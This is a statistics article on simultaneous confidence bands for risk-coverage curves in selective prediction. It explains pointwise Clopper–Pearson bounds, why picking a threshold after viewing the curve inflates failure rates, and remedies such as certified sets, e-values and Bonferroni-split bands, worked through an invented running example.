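# Simultaneous confidence bands for risk-coverage curves

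## The risk-coverage curve and the data it is drawn from

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system gives each of its answers a confidence score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the system's answer is used; otherwise the case goes to a specialist. A risk-coverage curve shows, for each possible threshold, the share of cases the system would answer and the error rate among those answers. People usually choose a threshold by looking at this curve. But the curve is drawn from a limited number of labelled cases, so the true error rate at the chosen point may well be higher than the plotted one. Simultaneous confidence bands give a bound on this gap that stays valid however the user chooses the point.

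In 1970, Chow analyzed classification with rejection and assigned one penalty to an error and another to a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, objected that in many applications nobody can specify such penalties, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. They worked from the risk-coverage curve instead. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and a procedure looks for the threshold that meets it with as much coverage as possible.

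### Coverage and selective risk

Write t for the threshold. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers:

φ(t) = P(score ≥ t)

Some papers on language models call it participation. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases:

R(t) = P(error and score ≥ t) / P(score ≥ t)

Both probabilities refer to the population from which the cases are drawn. If the threshold is so high that no case passes, the denominator is zero and selective risk is undefined. If it is low enough that the system answers every case, R(t) is the system's ordinary error rate. Plotting R(t) against φ(t) as t varies gives the population risk-coverage curve.

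Nobody sees that curve. What the user has is calibration data: n labelled cases that played no part in training, on which to choose or certify a threshold. (The word has nothing to do here with whether a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten.) If m of the n cases score at or above t, and the system gets k of those m wrong, the estimates are

empirical coverage = m/n, empirical selective risk = k/m

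and these pairs, plotted for every t, make the empirical curve. The distinction matters even for summaries of the whole curve. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that the usual estimates of the area under it are in general biased in finite samples, though they converge on the population value as the sample grows.

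With the right score, a single threshold is the best rule available for deciding which cases to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three aims: the lowest total loss when each rejection counts as a loss, the largest coverage under a limit on risk, and the lowest risk under a minimum coverage. All three lead to the same rule, which is to answer when the probability of error on the case at hand is below a cut-off, choosing at random, if necessary, for cases exactly on it. Real confidence scores only approximate that probability, but they don't need to match its value, because the curve depends only on the order in which the score ranks the cases.

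### The running example

This example uses invented data for a system with n = 1,000 calibration cases, with round counts to keep the arithmetic simple. Before anyone looked at the labels, the user chose five thresholds, from t₁, the strictest, to t₅, which accepts every case. The target risk α, the highest selective risk the user will accept, is 5%. The failure probability δ, the chance over the draw of the calibration data that a stated bound is wrong, is 0.05.

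| Threshold | Accepted cases m | Errors k | Empirical coverage | Empirical risk | Error rate among the cases this threshold adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 200 | 2 | 20% | 1% | 2/200 = 1% |
| t₂ | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 6/200 = 3% |
| t₃ | 600 | 18 | 60% | 3% | 10/200 = 5% |
| t₄ | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% | 22/200 = 11% |
| t₅ | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% | 40/200 = 20% |

A score with no information would give a risk of 8% at every coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives the best possible curve for a given overall accuracy, assuming a perfect score that singles out every error. With 92% of answers correct, that score would have zero risk up to 92% coverage and a risk of 1 − 0.92/c at any higher coverage c. At 80% coverage, the example curve has a risk of 5%, compared with 8% for the uninformative score and zero for the perfect one.

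At t₄, the system answers four in five cases and its empirical risk, 40/800, exactly meets the 5% target. Choosing t₄ for that reason treats the empirical risk as the population risk. Any useful upper bound on the population risk lies above the empirical estimate, so no such bound can certify t₄ at 5%.

### Why the empirical curve is jagged and need not fall

If no two scores tie, the empirical curve has one point per case. The i-th point gives the error rate among the i most confident cases. Coverage increases in steps of 1/n, here a tenth of a percentage point. Risk changes in steps of about 1/i, which are large at the left end of the curve and tiny at the right.

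Suppose the two errors among the 200 most confident cases are at ranks 12 and 150. The curve is then zero up to rank 11, jumps to 8.3% at rank 12, falls gradually to 0.7% at rank 149, jumps to 1.3% at rank 150 and falls to 1% at rank 200. If the most confident case had been wrong, the curve would have started at 100%. The population curve need not have any of these jumps. With a true risk of 3%, the standard deviation of k/m is 3.8 percentage points when m = 20 and 0.7 points when m = 600. Each point on the curve also includes all the cases used for the points to its left, so one unlucky early error raises a long stretch of the curve.

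Published comparisons sometimes rest on this part of the curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports operating points from the curve for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When the language model Qwen-7B checks its own answers, its error at 80% coverage is 27.1%, against 36.9% with a baseline score. Its coverage at 10% error is 46.3%, against 0.9% with the baseline. The error rates at 80% coverage are calculated over most of the questions, but the 0.9% depends on fewer than one question in a hundred, so a couple of different answers there could have changed it a good deal.

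Sampling noise can keep a curve from falling as coverage shrinks, but the population curve can rise too. The risk at any threshold is a weighted average of the risk at a higher threshold and the error rate of the slice of cases between the two. Raising the threshold therefore reduces risk only if the slice it drops has a higher error rate than the cases it keeps. In the example, going from t₄ to t₃ drops 200 cases with an 11% error rate and keeps 600 with a 3% error rate. For the curve never to rise, every slice must have an error rate at least as high as that of all the cases scored above it, taken together. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, call a score with this property rank-calibrated and prove that its selective risk never rises as the threshold increases.

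Confidence scores often don't make risk fall as coverage shrinks. The same authors ran six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. They write that risk declines sharply as coverage shrinks, but in their table all six models have higher risk at the listed coverages of 90% and 80% than at full coverage. GPT-5.2 gets 65% of all the questions wrong, 67.5% at 90% coverage and 65.6% at 80%. The increases are small, and the six results are far from independent because the runs share the same questions and the same separate model that supplies the confidence score. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, every model's risk falls.

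Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, show a plainer case among image classifiers. The risk of one network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never falls below 5%, and at low coverage it rises as the network answers less. The network is accurate, but its confidence score is poor. When Cattelan and Silva replaced the score without retraining the network, it reached 2% error at 55.3% coverage.

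Average risk can also fall as coverage shrinks while the risk for one group rises. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) traces curves for separate groups within five data sets. Average accuracy improved on all five as coverage shrank. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell in the worst-served group because the classifier was wrong more often about the people in that group it was more confident about.

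A user who wants a certificate needs a reason to believe the curve falls before relying on a bound that assumes it does. The bound below makes no such assumption.

### A bound at one threshold

Suppose the user chose a single threshold t before seeing any labels, and the calibration cases are independent draws from the population. The number m of cases that clear the threshold is random. Given m, the accepted cases behave like m independent draws from the part of the population that the system answers, and each is wrong with probability R(t). The error count k therefore follows a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R(t). Geifman and El-Yaniv use this step to establish the bound for each possible value of m, then average over those values, so the bound still holds when m is random.

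Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, showed how to turn a binomial count into limits on the underlying proportion. For risk only the upper limit matters. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound B is the largest error rate b at which k or fewer errors in m cases would still have probability δ. The chance of so few errors shrinks as b grows, so for k < m the bound is the one solution of

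C(m,0)(1−b)^m + C(m,1) b(1−b)^(m−1) + … + C(m,k) b^k (1−b)^(m−k) = δ

where C(m,j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of m. The guarantee follows in one move. If the true risk were above B, then an error count as low as k would have had a probability below δ under that true risk. Counts that far down in the lower tail turn up, all together, with probability at most δ. So the bound falls short of the true risk for at most a fraction δ of the calibration sets one might have drawn.

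For t₃ in the example, m = 600 and k = 18. The computation tries out error rates until the probability of 18 or fewer errors reaches 5%:

| Supposed true risk b | Probability of 18 or fewer errors in 600 |
|---|---|
| 3.00% | 56% |
| 4.00% | 12.3% |
| 4.40% | 5.2% |
| 4.42% | 4.96% |
| 5.00% | 1.1% |

The solution is just under 4.42%. This bound is above the 3% estimate but below the 5% target, so a user who had chosen t₃ in advance could certify it. The last row leads to the same conclusion, because if the true risk were 5%, the probability of a count of 18 or fewer would be only 1.1%, which is less than δ.

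With no errors among the m accepted cases, the equation becomes (1−b)^m = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m). At δ = 0.05, ten error-free cases give a bound of 26%, and certifying a risk of 5% takes at least 59, however good the system is. The bound is therefore loose at the left end of the curve, where few cases are accepted.

Geifman and El-Yaniv call this the tightest numerical bound possible in its setting and note that bounds with a simple formula, such as the one from Hoeffding's inequality, are somewhat looser. Here the difference is large. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the estimate, which for t₃ gives 3% + 5% = 8%, so t₃ can no longer be certified.

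The exact method is also conservative. Error counts are whole numbers, so the bound's probability of failure is usually below δ. If the true risk at t₃ were 4.42%, the bound would fail with a probability of 5.0%. At 4.41%, that probability would be only 3.1%, because a count of 18 would no longer produce a bound that is too low. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that exact intervals hold at least as often as their stated level, which is why some regulators insist on them, but are wider as a result.

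The bound also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided, a choice that cannot be recovered from the data. The 4.4% bound puts the whole 5% failure probability on one side. A two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, would have its upper end at 4.7%. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, includes a warning that the user must choose between the two before seeing the count and keep to that choice whatever the count is.

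The 4.4% is a pointwise bound, so its 95% guarantee applies if the user picked t₃ before seeing the curve, but not if they picked it because its count looked good. A simultaneous band is a set of upper bounds, one for each threshold under consideration, that all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can then study the whole curve, choose any of those thresholds for any reason and still rely on its bound, though the bounds will usually be higher than the pointwise ones.

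## Why choosing a threshold after seeing the curve breaks a pointwise bound

A user who wants as much coverage as the target risk allows rarely settles on one threshold in advance. The usual rule is to compute a pointwise bound at every threshold on the curve, then take the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound is at or below the target. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, call this greedy pointwise calibration. In the running example, with δ = 0.05 at each threshold, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are:

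| Threshold | Errors / accepted | Empirical risk | Pointwise bound | At or below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 2/200 | 1% | 3.1% | yes |
| t₂ | 8/400 | 2% | 3.6% | yes |
| t₃ | 18/600 | 3% | 4.4% | yes |
| t₄ | 40/800 | 5% | 6.5% | no |
| t₅ | 80/1,000 | 8% | 9.6% | no |

The rule selects t₃, which has 60% coverage and a bound of 4.4%, but this bound lacks the 95% guarantee it would have if the user had committed to t₃ in advance.

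### How the choice undoes the guarantee

Suppose the score were uninformative and the population risk were 5.1% at all five thresholds. Any certificate that the risk is at most 5% would then be false. The bound at t₁ would still fall below 5% if the system made 4 or fewer errors on the 200 accepted cases. The same would happen at t₂ with 12 or fewer errors in 400, and at t₄ with 29 or fewer in 800. The Clopper–Pearson construction keeps the probability of each of these outcomes below 5%.

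A user committed to t₂ issues a false certificate only if the count at t₂ is unusually low, but a user who follows the rule issues one if this happens at any of the five thresholds. When a count is near its expected value, the bound is above the target and the rule discards that threshold, so the user chooses only among thresholds with unusually low counts. Each of the five bounds still holds with probability 95%, but that guarantee does not apply to a bound the user picked because it was low.

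If the counts at K thresholds were independent, and each bound failed with probability exactly δ, the probability of at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − δ)^K

If each bound fails independently with probability δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one fails is 23% for five thresholds and 64% for twenty. Without independence, the chance for K thresholds is at most Kδ, capped at 1. For twenty thresholds this limit is 100%, so it is uninformative. Sesia and Svetnik give this limit for their rule and call it pessimistic, because risk estimates at neighbouring thresholds are positively correlated.

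The correlation arises because the accepted sets overlap. The t₃ bound uses 600 cases, and the t₂ bound uses 400 of the same cases. If the risk is the same at two thresholds that accept m₁ and m₂ cases, with m₁ < m₂, the correlation between their empirical risks is √(m₁/m₂). For t₂ and t₃ that is 0.82. For two thresholds one case apart near the right end of the curve it is almost 1, so the second threshold adds very little chance of a misleadingly low empirical risk.

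### The same problem in clinical trials

When the risk is the same at every threshold, the failure rate is a classical quantity from sequential testing. The answers, ranked from most to least confident, form a sequence in which each is wrong with the same probability. Computing a bound at each threshold amounts to testing the same hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate, as the organisers of a clinical trial do when they check for a significant result after every batch of patients.

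In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often repeated testing leads to a false rejection. Their binomial table assumes a true proportion of one half and a two-sided test after every observation. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s*, a 2014 post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, reproduces the table by simulation, with 10,000 runs per entry. At a nominal 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection was about 6% by the 10th observation, 17% by the 50th and 26% by the 150th. Nearly all the simulated values matched the exact ones to the first significant figure, so these percentages are approximate.

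A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the failure rates for tests at equally spaced points when responses are normally distributed. The middle column below shows the rates if the tests were independent.

| Number of tests at the 5% level | If the tests were independent | Repeated tests on accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
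| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 53% |

At twenty looks, the overlap between tests removes well over half of the inflation, but the false rejection rate is still five times the 5% that the user expects. If a trial continued forever, a false rejection would eventually be certain, whereas a scan over a calibration set ends because the set is finite.

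The five thresholds in the example are equally spaced, so they correspond to the row for five tests. The trial figures are for two-sided tests, but the bound on risk is one-sided. Five one-sided tests at the 5% level give a false pass about 13% of the time under the normal approximation, and the rate would be a little lower with exact binomial bounds because they are conservative. A trial stops at the first significant result, whereas the threshold rule takes the last passing threshold, but in both cases an error occurs if there is at least one false pass.

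Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper with two others, explained the result to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how he showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among ten tests would have meant testing at 0.5%. The correlation between looks therefore reduces both the error inflation and the correction needed.

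Selection also biases the estimate itself, as simulated trials show. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of a biostatistics course, simulates trials with ten looks at the data, a properly corrected significance level and a true effect of 0.35. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimated effect was 0.53. The correction controls the false positive rate but leaves the estimate too favourable. A user who picks a threshold partly because its empirical risk is low should likewise expect the population risk to be somewhat higher than the plotted risk, even if the bound at that threshold is valid.

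### When the damage is large and when it is small

Certification errors arise only at thresholds whose population risk exceeds the target, so the chance of a false certificate depends on how many such thresholds there are and how likely each is to pass.

This depends largely on the shape of the curve. If the example's population curve went exactly through the plotted points, t₅, at 8%, would be the only threshold above the 5% target. It would pass only with 38 or fewer errors, when 80 are expected, and the probability of that is below one in a million. The rule would therefore be safe in practice even without a correction for choosing the threshold after seeing the curve.

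A finer grid between t₄ and t₅ would change this only a little. If one in five added cases is an error, the risk is already 5.4% at 820 accepted cases and 5.7% at 840. Only the first few thresholds past the crossing point have a realistic chance of passing, and they share nearly all their cases, so the failure rate stays close to δ. If the curve is flat just above the target, every threshold has a realistic chance of passing. The repeated-tests figures describe this case and apply in full only when the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

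Choosing a threshold after seeing the curve is a bigger problem when few cases are accepted, because chance affects the observed risk more. With 59 accepted cases, the fewest that can certify a risk of 5% at δ = 0.05, a threshold with a true risk of 6% passes if there are no errors, which happens 2.6% of the time. With 400 accepted cases, a threshold with the same true risk passes only 0.4% of the time. The danger of selecting a threshold whose true risk is well above the target is therefore mainly at the left end of the curve, where coverage is low, and for scores that rank some wrong answers among the most confident.

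Scanning more thresholds also makes the bound less reliable, though by less than the formula for independent tests suggests, because thresholds added between existing ones accept mostly the same cases. Extending the scan to much smaller accepted sets does more harm, because the error counts there are only loosely correlated with those for larger sets.

### What experiments have measured

*Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on an image-labelling task. The task is to list which of 80 kinds of object appear in each photograph from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A threshold on the network's scores decides which labels go on the list. A lenient threshold misses few objects but adds many wrong labels, and a strict one does the reverse. No case goes to a person here, but the user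 still has to choose a point on a curve and then state a bound on the error at that point.

Methods for controlling such errors normally require the user to name the target risk before seeing any data. Nguyen and colleagues modelled a user who instead first picks the threshold that minimises the sum of the empirical false negative rate (the share of present objects that the system misses) and the empirical false positive rate (the share of absent objects that it lists). The user then computes an upper bound on the false negative rate at that threshold and reports it as the guaranteed level, which therefore depends on the calibration data.

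The experiment used about 60,000 labelled images held out from training. Each of 20,000 runs split these images at random into two halves, drew n calibration images from one half, chose the threshold from a grid of 500, and computed the bound with δ = 0.1. The bound, due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, is valid at any single threshold fixed beforehand and is among the tightest known. The false negative rate on the other half served as an estimate of the true rate.

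The true rate exceeded the reported level in 14% of runs at both n = 300 and n = 500, above the bound's 10% limit. With 20,000 runs, sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point, too small to explain the excess. The excess may understate the effect of choosing the threshold after seeing the curve, because the bound may fail less than 10% of the time at a fixed threshold. Nguyen and colleagues remove the excess by resampling the calibration data.

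An excess of four points is modest next to the 64% of the independence formula, partly because the user in the experiment chose the threshold that minimised the sum of two error rates. That rule only partly favours thresholds whose false negative rate is low by chance, because the false positive rate also affects the choice. The greedy rule selects on the bound directly, and in Sesia and Svetnik's oncology simulation it failed about 19% of the time at worst, compared with a nominal 10%.

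Using no bound at all does far more harm than choosing a threshold with a pointwise bound. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated a detector with 200 calibration cases and chose the highest-coverage threshold whose empirical risk met the target. With a 5% target, the risk on 5,000 fresh cases exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the detector's overall error rate. This rule picks a threshold where the empirical risk only just meets the target, so whether the true risk also meets it is a matter of chance. A pointwise bound at least requires the empirical risk to be below the target by some margin.

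The same simulations confirm that the shape of the curve matters. With an overall error rate of 10%, raising the target from 5% to 10% cut the failure rate from 49% to 9%, and at a target of 20% there were no failures. Once the target reaches the overall error rate, hardly any threshold on a falling curve has a risk above the target, so even an uncorrected choice is unlikely to fail.

In the simulations, choosing among pointwise bounds raised the failure rate moderately, from the promised 10% to 14% and 19%. For a low-stakes system with a steep curve, some users may reasonably accept that. But these rates are specific to particular curves and to selection rules precise enough to simulate. Nguyen and colleagues observe that, in real problems, people tend to choose thresholds by looking at plots and using their intuition about the domain. Nobody can repeat such a choice 20,000 times to measure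 how often it fails, and the user doesn't know the population curve, which would show whether the case is a mild one.

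## Deciding what must stay open until the curve has been seen

The right guarantee depends on which decisions the user leaves until after seeing the curve. Each decision left open adds ways for the stated bound to be wrong, and covering decisions the user doesn't need to leave open makes the guarantee looser than necessary. It helps to write down first whether the threshold, the target risk, or both are still open.

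| Settled before seeing the labels | Still open | Guarantee that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The target risk | A pointwise bound on data that played no part in choosing the threshold |
| The target risk | The threshold | A certified set of thresholds |
| Neither | Both | A simultaneous band |

If the user chose t₃ before seeing any calibration labels, perhaps from the curve on an earlier batch of cases, its pointwise bound of 4.4% supports every target from 4.4% upwards. With a single threshold, the user can therefore choose the target late without needing a wider bound.

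A user with a fixed target, perhaps from a contract, may still want to choose the threshold after seeing the curve. A certified set allows this. It is a set of thresholds, computed from the calibration data, such that with probability at least 1 − δ every threshold in it has a selective risk of at most α. The user can then choose among them for any reason, such as coverage, the reviewers' workload or the error rate in one group. Testing the thresholds from strictest to most lenient, in an order fixed beforehand, and stopping at the first failure gives such a set without correcting δ for multiple tests. In the example, the set at 5% contains t₁, t₂ and t₃.

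*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers two certificates for a system that uses formal proofs to decide which of a language model's answers to accept. One holds over all candidate thresholds but requires a Bonferroni correction. The other lets the user choose a threshold on development data, then applies an uncorrected bound to a separate calibration split. Most earlier certificates cover a single target specified in advance, which is how *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, among others.

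### Why a certified set does not let the target move

With a 5% target, the user in the example chooses t₃, which gives 60% coverage. At t₄, coverage is 80% and the pointwise bound is 6.5%. After seeing this, the user may well decide that 6.5% is good enough. The set certified at 5% is still valid for that looser target, but it doesn't contain t₄. Certifying a new set at 6.5% on the same data means choosing the target because t₄ passes it.

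Two thresholds are enough to show the problem. Suppose the stricter one has a true risk of 3% and accepts 400 calibration cases, while the other has a true risk of 6% and accepts 800, including those 400. The user tests the stricter threshold first and tests the other only if the first passes, using δ = 0.05 each time.

- At a target of 5%, the only possible error is to certify the second threshold, which passes with 29 or fewer errors in 800.
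- At a target of 2%, both risks are too high, but the second threshold gets a test only if the first passes. An error therefore requires the first to pass, which takes 3 or fewer errors in 400.

Each procedure fails with probability at most δ. An analyst who picks the target after seeing the counts can fail in either way, and the two failures can occur on different calibration sets, so the total probability of failure can reach 2δ.

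Both errors are rare at these targets, about 0.2% each, because 2% and 5% are well below the true risks. But an analyst who has seen the counts is likely to pick a more tempting target, and the most tempting one for any threshold is its pointwise bound, the lowest target it can pass. That bound is below the true risk at the first threshold if there are 6 or fewer errors, and at the second if there are 36 or fewer. Each happens about 4% of the time, and at least one happens about 7% of the time.

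A steep curve protects the user only while the target is fixed. If the true risk at t₅ is 8%, t₅ almost never passes a 5% target. But the pointwise bound at t₅ falls below 8% in about 4% of calibration draws, and a user who wants full coverage and is willing to adjust the target would quote that bound.

A simultaneous band lets the user choose the target risk after seeing the curve. Let B(t) be the band's upper bound on the true risk R(t) at threshold t. If B(t) ≥ R(t) at every threshold under consideration, then for any target a, however the user chose it, every threshold with B(t) ≤ a has a true risk of at most a. The band therefore provides a certified set of thresholds for every target, with a total failure probability of δ.

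### Levels chosen after seeing the data

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) solved a closely related problem in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each case, and the set contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance, such as 95%. With two classes, an analyst may find that most of the 95% sets contain both, which is useless, and want to try 80% instead, but the standard guarantee doesn't allow for changing the level after seeing the sets.

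In Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's setting, each candidate answer has a score for how badly it fits the case, and the prediction set contains every candidate with a score of at most q. The set contains the right answer with probability F(q), where F is the distribution function of the right answer's score. They compute a lower limit on F that holds for all q together with probability 1 − δ. For each miss rate a, they choose q so that this limit is at least 1 − a. With probability 1 − δ, the sets then miss the right answer at most a fraction a of the time for every a at once, so the analyst can raise the miss rate from 5% to 20% after seeing the results. An analyst who would never accept a miss rate above 50% can limit the guarantee to rates up to 50%.

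Waiting to choose a level until the curve has been seen may add little to the margin of error. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, a simple band based on the DKW inequality has a margin of 4.3 percentage points at every level. The comparable formula for one level fixed beforehand gives 3.9 points, though an exact binomial calculation would give a smaller margin.

The argument also applies to selective risk, but the construction doesn't carry over directly. The miss rate depends on one distribution function and can only fall as q grows, whereas selective risk is a ratio of two probabilities and can rise or fall as the threshold changes.

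A user may also want to choose δ after seeing the curve. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the common practice of reporting whichever of the levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 a result just passes. Suppose the risk at a threshold equals the target, so that a certificate is false, and the p-value is uniformly distributed. The analyst then reports 0.05 in 4% of draws, 0.01 in 0.9% and 0.001 in 0.1%. Dividing each probability by its reported level and adding gives 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7. If the level were fixed beforehand, the result would be at most 1.

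E-values keep this sum at or below 1 however the analyst picks the level. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, here that the risk is at or above the target. The analyst may certify at any level δ̂ for which the e-value e is at least 1/δ̂. Let V be 1 if the certificate is false and 0 otherwise. Then V/δ̂ is never larger than e, so

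E[V/δ̂] ≤ 1

Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, shows that the p-values with this property are exactly the reciprocals of e-values. (The α in his title is a test level, which corresponds to δ here.) The property doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of certificates are false in the draws where the analyst states 1%. A guarantee of that kind, conditional on the stated level, is generally unattainable.

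The running example shows the price. A likelihood ratio can serve as an e-value for the hypothesis that the risk at t₃ is 5% or more. It compares the probability of the observed errors under a risk of 3%, which the user must choose beforehand, with their probability under 5%:

(0.03/0.05)^18 × (0.97/0.95)^582 ≈ 18.7

The user can state a failure probability of 1/18.7, or 5.3%, whereas the exact binomial p-value is 1.1%. So the e-value is just too small for a 5% certificate, which the ordinary test gives easily, even though 3% is the most favourable alternative for these data.

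E-values can also allow a late choice of target, again with a guarantee that holds on average. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, form a series of possible selections from a batch of cases and estimate the error share of each. The user can look at these before picking one. Their theorem keeps the average ratio of the true error share to the estimate at or below 1. An estimate can still be five times too low in one draw in ten, provided the ratio averages about a half in the others. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, keep the target fixed and certify a menu of actions. Any late choice from the menu has an expected loss within the target, so the menu is the counterpart of a certified set for a guarantee on average.

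### Guarantees that hold only on average

A high-probability guarantee concerns the calibration set the user actually has. If t̂ is the threshold computed from that set, the guarantee is

P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Several recent conformal methods promise something else:

P(the answer is wrong | the system answers) ≤ α

This probability is taken over both the calibration draw and the new case, and there is no δ.

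Suppose the chosen threshold has a true risk of 3% in 80% of calibration draws and 12% in the other 20%. If coverage is the same in all draws, the average risk is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. But one user in five is running a system with more than twice the target risk and cannot tell from the certificate. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 would rule this out.

The average can understate the risk in bad draws even more when those draws have low coverage, because each draw is weighted by the number of cases answered in it. With 60% coverage in the good draws and 20% in the bad ones, the average falls to 3.7%. But a high-probability guarantee doesn't limit the risk in the draws where it fails. If the risk were 5% in 95% of draws and 50% in the rest, the average would be 7.25%.

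An average guarantee makes sense for an organisation that recalibrates often and cares about its total errors. A user who calibrates once and runs the system for years depends on a single calibration sample, so a high-probability guarantee is usually better.

The best-known average method is conformal risk control. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) describes it as picking the least cautious setting at which the calibration losses, plus the worst possible loss on one new case, still average at most α. The proof requires that each case's loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, and Angelopoulos notes that without this condition the method can fail arbitrarily badly. Selective prediction breaks the condition. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a case handed to a person α, then the average loss is at most α exactly when the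 selective risk is. Raising the threshold past a wrong answer lowers that case's loss from 1 to α, but raising it past a right answer increases the loss from 0 to α.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, apply a rule of this type to language models. It takes the most lenient threshold at which

k + 1 ≤ αm

If the running example allowed a threshold at every score and the 22 errors between t₃ and t₄ were evenly spread, the rule would accept about 783 cases, with an empirical risk of 4.9%. The method keeps so many cases because it leaves almost no margin for sampling error. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, with the model Qwen2.5-14B and a 5% target, it kept 72% of the right answers, against 62% for a Clopper–Pearson rule. The Clopper–Pearson rule also lacks a full 95% guarantee, because it scans all thresholds with an uncorrected bound. In another test of the method, the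 error rate averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits at a 5% target, so nearly half the splits could have exceeded the target.

Wang and colleagues also claim a finite-sample theorem, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose the error rate is 6% at every score and the target is 5%. If the 20 most confident cases are all correct, then k + 1 = 1 = αm and the rule accepts. This happens in 0.94^20, or 29%, of draws. The error rate among accepted cases is 6% whichever threshold the rule picks, so the average is also 6%, above the target. The proof treats the calibration cases and the new case symmetrically, although the rule fits its threshold only to the calibration cases.

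Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a similar loss and claim control only as the calibration set grows. With a 15% target, their average error rates were 14.3% and 13.8% on two question sets. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a finite-sample result for a finite grid of thresholds. The excess over the target shrinks like 1/√n and grows only logarithmically with the grid size. At n = 50,000 it is about 4% of the target.

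Angelopoulos's remedy is to measure how much the average loss changes when one case is removed from the calibration set, and to lower the target loss by that amount, β. He tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, and estimated β at 0.006. The correction raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above it. Learn-then-Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee, was far more conservative at δ = 0.1, and its results varied more between draws.

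The correction has two weak points. First, Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling and leaves a proof for that estimate to future work. Second, β applies to a loss averaged over all cases, so it has to be divided by coverage to give the excess in selective risk. His bound on selective accuracy omits this division. An excess of 0.006 in the loss is 0.6 percentage points of selective risk at full coverage, but 3 points at 20% coverage.

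## Building a band on a fixed grid of thresholds

A simultaneous band needs little beyond the pointwise bound. The user lists K thresholds in advance and divides the failure probability among them, in these steps:

1. Freeze the model, the confidence score and everything else that affects either. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* this covers the whole chain from writing an answer to searching for its formal proof.
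2. Write down K thresholds before seeing any calibration label.
3. Run the system on the calibration cases and count, at each threshold, the accepted cases m and the errors k.
4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at each threshold at level δ/K instead of δ. If a threshold accepts no cases, set its bound to 100%.
5. Look at all the bounds and choose any threshold on the list, for any reason.

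The bound in step 4 is the 1 − δ/K quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k, which most statistics software computes with one function call. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classifiers, uses this method with a total failure probability of 0.05. Among the rules that meet the target, it picks the one that accepts the most calibration images. The rules on its list use several different scores, which the same division of δ allows.

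The proof takes a few lines. Pick one threshold t on the list. The user fixed it before seeing any label, so the pointwise guarantee applies, and the Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ/K falls below R(t) with probability at most δ/K. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(at least one of the K bounds is too low) ≤ K × δ/K = δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold simultaneously, including the one the user chooses. The proof makes no assumption about how the counts at different thresholds are related, so it is still valid when the accepted sets overlap. The overlap does make the band wider than necessary, because adding the failure probabilities doesn't account for it.

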